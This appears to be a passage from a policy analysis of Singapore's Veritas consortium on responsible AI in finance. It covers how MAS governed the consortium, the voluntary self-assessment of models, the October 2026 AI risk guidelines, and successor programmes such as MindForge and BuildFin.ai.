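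Two members contributed new case studies. Swiss Re returned to predictive underwriting and assessed its transparency. This application, like customer marketing, had now been assessed in more than one way. Swiss Re concluded that transparency could add value for customers and insurers, though MAS did not quantify that value in its summary. Google applied the methods to the detection of fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India, and compared its own AI principles and processes with them. This was the only named case study by a technology company on its own product. It also extended Veritas beyond Singapore, as MAS had intended from the start.

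In 2022 MAS was working with two other Singapore agencies to include the toolkit in a national framework for testing AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* reports the launch of a version that combines the toolkit with AI Verify, a broader set of open-source testing tools. AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* lists this version's developers as AI Verify, MAS Veritas and Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Accenture and Bank of China are no longer listed. Shameek Kundu, who had represented Truera on the transparency team in the earlier phases, was still involved and spoke at the launch as the foundation's executive director.

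## How much control did MAS have over the consortium?

MAS largely decided what the consortium worked on, but left firms free to ignore the results. It brought the members together, chose the first subjects and announced the findings, while the members wrote the methods. MAS was firmer in October 2026, when it issued guidelines on AI risk for every financial institution, but these also carry no penalties of their own.

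### What MAS did as convenor

On the day MAS named the 17 founders, it announced which three areas they would start with and when they would report. It invited other interested organisations to join but gave no criteria for admission. In May 2020 it announced which members would work on which use case, and in January 2021 it set out the plan for Phase Two, including the insurance topics. It may have consulted the members before any of these decisions.

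After the launch, the officials who spoke for Veritas were mainly from the fintech side of MAS, which suggests that this side ran the work. Li Xuchun headed the AI Development Office in MAS's FinTech & Innovation Group, according to Accenture's *Evolving financial services*. Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief fintech officer, commented on the project several times between 2020 and 2022. In May 2020 he said he hoped Veritas would "speed up the adoption of AI in financial services in the right direction", The Business Times reported. MAS's website lists fintech under "Development", separately from "Regulation".

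The day-to-day work therefore probably fell under MAS's job of promotion rather than supervision. A bank can discuss the weaknesses of its credit model more freely with fintech staff than with a supervisor who might act on them, but staff whose job is to encourage the use of AI have less reason to insist on a test that many systems would fail. No source describes what part, if any, MAS's supervisors played in writing the methods.

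### Who chose the core teams?

HSBC (2021) described itself as one of two banks "selected by" the MAS-led consortium for Phase One. The other was evidently UOB. Truera announced that it had "been selected" to co-lead the work on transparency, but did not say by whom. MAS wrote in 2022 only that four core teams "were formed".

MAS probably had the final say, since it led the group and announced the teams. But HSBC's wording, taken literally, means the whole consortium chose them. Members may also have volunteered for subjects they knew, with MAS approving the result. That would explain why Swiss Re worked on underwriting and the two Phase One banks worked on lending and marketing.

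Who chose the participants matters most in Truera's case, because of its commercial interest in the method. If MAS chose Truera, the regulator itself gave a vendor its role in the consortium. If the members chose it, Standard Chartered, a Truera customer, may have had a say.

David Hardoon, MAS's adviser on AI, had promised firms "guideposts", which suggests that MAS wanted to steer them without dictating the details. Choosing the authors would have been one way to do this, because a regulator that puts a bank, a consultancy and a vendor on a team can leave the drafting to them and still know roughly what kind of method they will produce.

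### Who managed the programme?

EY had the largest supporting role at the start. The Monetary Authority of Singapore said in 2019 that EY was working closely with it on the framework and the measures, and would write the report on the consortium's findings. SGInnovate, a state-owned company, brought in outside experts. EY remained a core member in Phase One, but no source mentions a task for it after that.

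Accenture later took on at least part of the management. In a testimonial on the firm's website, Li praised its "collaborative, strategic programme management" as well as its research. Accenture also claims on that page that it and MAS "established the Veritas industry consortium". This cannot be right for 2019, because Accenture is not among the 17 founders or in the May 2020 breakdown of 25 members. The earliest dated source to describe it as a member is Truera's announcement of March 2021.

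Accenture may have meant that it helped organise the consortium for Phase Two. The claim comes from a case study that advertises the firm's work, so MAS's own list from 2019 is better evidence.

It is also unclear who paid the consultancies. If MAS hired Accenture, it had a contractual hold over a firm that sat on three of the four core teams in Phase Two. If Accenture worked for free, it had more reason to recover its costs by advising banks on the methods afterwards.

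### No published rules

MAS's announcements of November 2019, January 2021 and February 2022 do not mention a charter, voting rule, funding arrangement or separate legal entity. The consortium may have had private terms of reference, since competing banks that share information about their systems would probably want something in writing.

Without published rules, outsiders can't tell how the members settled disagreements, such as whether a lender should compare approval rates or error rates between groups. In a simple vote in May 2020, the financial institutions could have outvoted everyone else 16 to 9. If the group needed unanimity, a single bank could have blocked a demanding test. If MAS decided, the method was closer to official policy than its voluntary status suggests.

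In 2022, MAS credited the white papers to the consortium rather than to itself, so it could promote the methods without making them its own requirements.

### Voluntary methods and self-assessment

The fairness method created no regulatory obligations, as Jamieson and Lai pointed out in an article for the law firm CNPLaw (2021). A bank that wanted to use it could run the open-source code on its own computers and check its own models. According to OpenGov Asia, the code would also be available as a service on APIX, an online platform that connects financial firms with technology suppliers, and a bank could ask one of those suppliers to validate its system. The bank would presumably pay this outside supplier, which would then have a reason to keep the bank happy.

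The method separated the people who build a system from those who judge it. Li (2021) named the three roles of developer, deployer and assessor. In a large bank, a data science team might build a marketing model, the loans department might use it, and a risk team might assess it. This offers some protection, because the risk team is not judging its own work. But all three may answer to the same chief executive, and MAS did not announce any requirement to publish the assessment or send it to the regulator.

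It made sense to start this way because banks were more likely to be open about their systems if a failed test had no consequences. Andy Maguire, then HSBC's chief operating officer, said the bank could experiment in Singapore and take the common principles to other markets. That would have appealed less if each experiment had risked a penalty. MAS also had little evidence in 2019 about which methods worked, and a binding rule could have locked in a bad one.

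One objection to this arrangement is that firms wrote the tests for their own systems, and vendors helped decide how much testing their customers needed. Truera's co-founder, Anupam Datta, described Veritas as a joint effort of "financial institutions, vendors, and the MAS". Borrowers and policyholders had no part in it. A firm that suspected its model was unfair could also choose not to run the test.

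Jamieson and Lai came close to this criticism when they wrote that it "remains to be seen" how the fairness principles would fare beyond simulated studies. Their reservation was about the evidence rather than the design, but the two are connected because firms that assess themselves can publish a simulated case and keep the results for their real systems private.

The arguments for the consortium's design are convincing on who should write the methods, but much less so on who should decide whether to use them. A bank's knowledge of credit models is a good reason to let it help write the methods, but not to make using them optional. MAS could have kept the consortium as it was and still required large lenders to assess their riskiest models and show supervisors the results.

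As a milder step, Jamieson and Lai suggested that MAS could extend the responsibilities of senior managers, under its guidelines on individual accountability, to the day-to-day operation of AI. A named manager would then have a personal reason to test a model, even if the firm still chose the method.

The consortium still relied on persuasion when it released version 2.0 of the toolkit in 2023. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* reported that the consortium would spend the coming years on training and on getting more firms to adopt the methods.

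### The guidelines of October 2026

MAS then added its own supervisory expectations. IBS Intelligence reported that MAS developed guidelines on AI risk while a handbook on the same subject was being developed in collaboration with MindForge, the successor to Veritas. MAS published the draft guidelines for comment on 13 November 2025 and was still reviewing the responses when MindForge completed its toolkit in March 2026.

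The guidelines set out what MAS expects, and the handbooks explain how a firm might meet those expectations. Linklaters describes three handbooks, one for executives, one with detailed guidance for the staff who carry out the work, and one with case studies from individual firms. The detailed handbook has four parts that match the draft guidelines, and MAS said that later editions would reflect its supervisory expectations. This gave MAS more influence over the content than it had through the FEAT Principles, which left members of Veritas to work out most of the detail.

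Firms also had influence over MAS. MindForge's members could show MAS what they considered practical before it had finished its guidelines, and other firms could respond to the consultation. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, strongly supported the aim of the guidelines in its reply. Respondents in general expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, according to MAS's summary, reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Benicia Tan, 2026). This is unsurprising because such an approach leaves firms a lot of discretion.

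The final guidelines came out on 7 October 2026 and apply to all types of AI. Xinhua lists four main expectations: firms should oversee AI with clear lines of accountability, manage its risks from design through to use, manage the risks of AI from third parties, and match their effort to the risk. Under the third, which continues an idea from FEAT, a firm is accountable for the AI in its services even when another company develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

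Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines apply from 7 October 2027, but firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6. If the final version keeps the order of the draft, Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and general risk management, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls on individual systems and the staff and infrastructure needed to run them. The part closest to the Veritas assessments would then have the later deadline.

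The guidelines have limited legal force. Breaching a guideline is not a criminal offence and attracts no civil penalty, according to MAS's explanation of its regulatory instruments, which the compliance website AML-CFT reproduces. But *Consequences of regulatory breach*, by Baker McKenzie, explains that how well a firm follows MAS's guidelines can affect the regulator's overall assessment of its risk. A firm that MAS considers risky can expect closer supervision. MAS could instead have issued a notice, the instrument it uses to impose binding requirements on a class of firms.

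In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but detailed enough that financial institutions would probably need major compliance projects.

MAS intended the draft to complement the FEAT Principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. It is unclear whether the final text mentions FEAT or Veritas, and Xinhua's brief report mentions neither. None of the four main expectations prescribes a fairness measure or an acceptable gap between groups, so a bank can apparently still choose both, as it could under Veritas.

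| Document | Who wrote it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas methods and toolkit, 2021–23 | Veritas consortium | None announced |
| MindForge handbooks, completed in March 2026 | MindForge consortium | None directly, but they explain how to meet MAS's guidelines |
| AI risk guidelines, October 2026 | MAS, after a consultation | No offence or civil penalty, but MAS may judge the firm riskier |

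### BuildFin.ai and the Future of Finance Institute

For AI agents, MAS has returned to the approach it took with Veritas, where industry works out a method before MAS says exactly what it expects. In July 2026, MAS and a group of firms published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. They developed it under BuildFin.ai, the programme that also includes the working group of former MindForge members.

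Lim describes the framework as a set of checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before it takes them. For example, if a company's agent tries to pay a supplier, a checkpoint could compare the amount with a spending limit and the supplier with an approved list, then stop the payment if either check fails. The case studies involve OCBC, Ant Financial, Visa and Mastercard, among others. MAS invited other firms to join the group and help shape later versions, much as it did with Veritas in 2019. It plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

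In June 2026, MAS also announced the Future of Finance Institute, a separate body to bring industry together and speed up the adoption of AI and tokenisation (representing assets such as bonds or deposits as digital tokens). Xinhua's *Singapore launches institute to drive AI finance innovation* (2026) reported that the institute would put existing collaborations under a single coordinating body, while MAS kept control of policy and regulation. According to Fintech News Singapore, these collaborations include the MindForge toolkit. BuildFin.ai may also come under the institute, but neither report names it.

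The institute started work on 3 November. Two weeks later it and MAS announced a sandbox in which financial firms can test agents that make transactions with digital money, within set limits. Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026) adds that the institute and MAS will supply developers with synthetic data, at first for tools against financial crime. That could help developers work around the secrecy of real customer data, which had limited Veritas.

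On paper, the institute separates promotion from regulation more clearly than Veritas did. Its board has members from MAS, financial institutions, technology firms and universities, though the announced categories again leave out consumers. In practice the separation is incomplete. Tan Nai Lun (2026) reported in *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* that the interim chief executive, Alan Lim, is keeping his job as head of MAS's financial infrastructure and AI office. ASIFMA addressed its comments on the draft guidelines to him in January.
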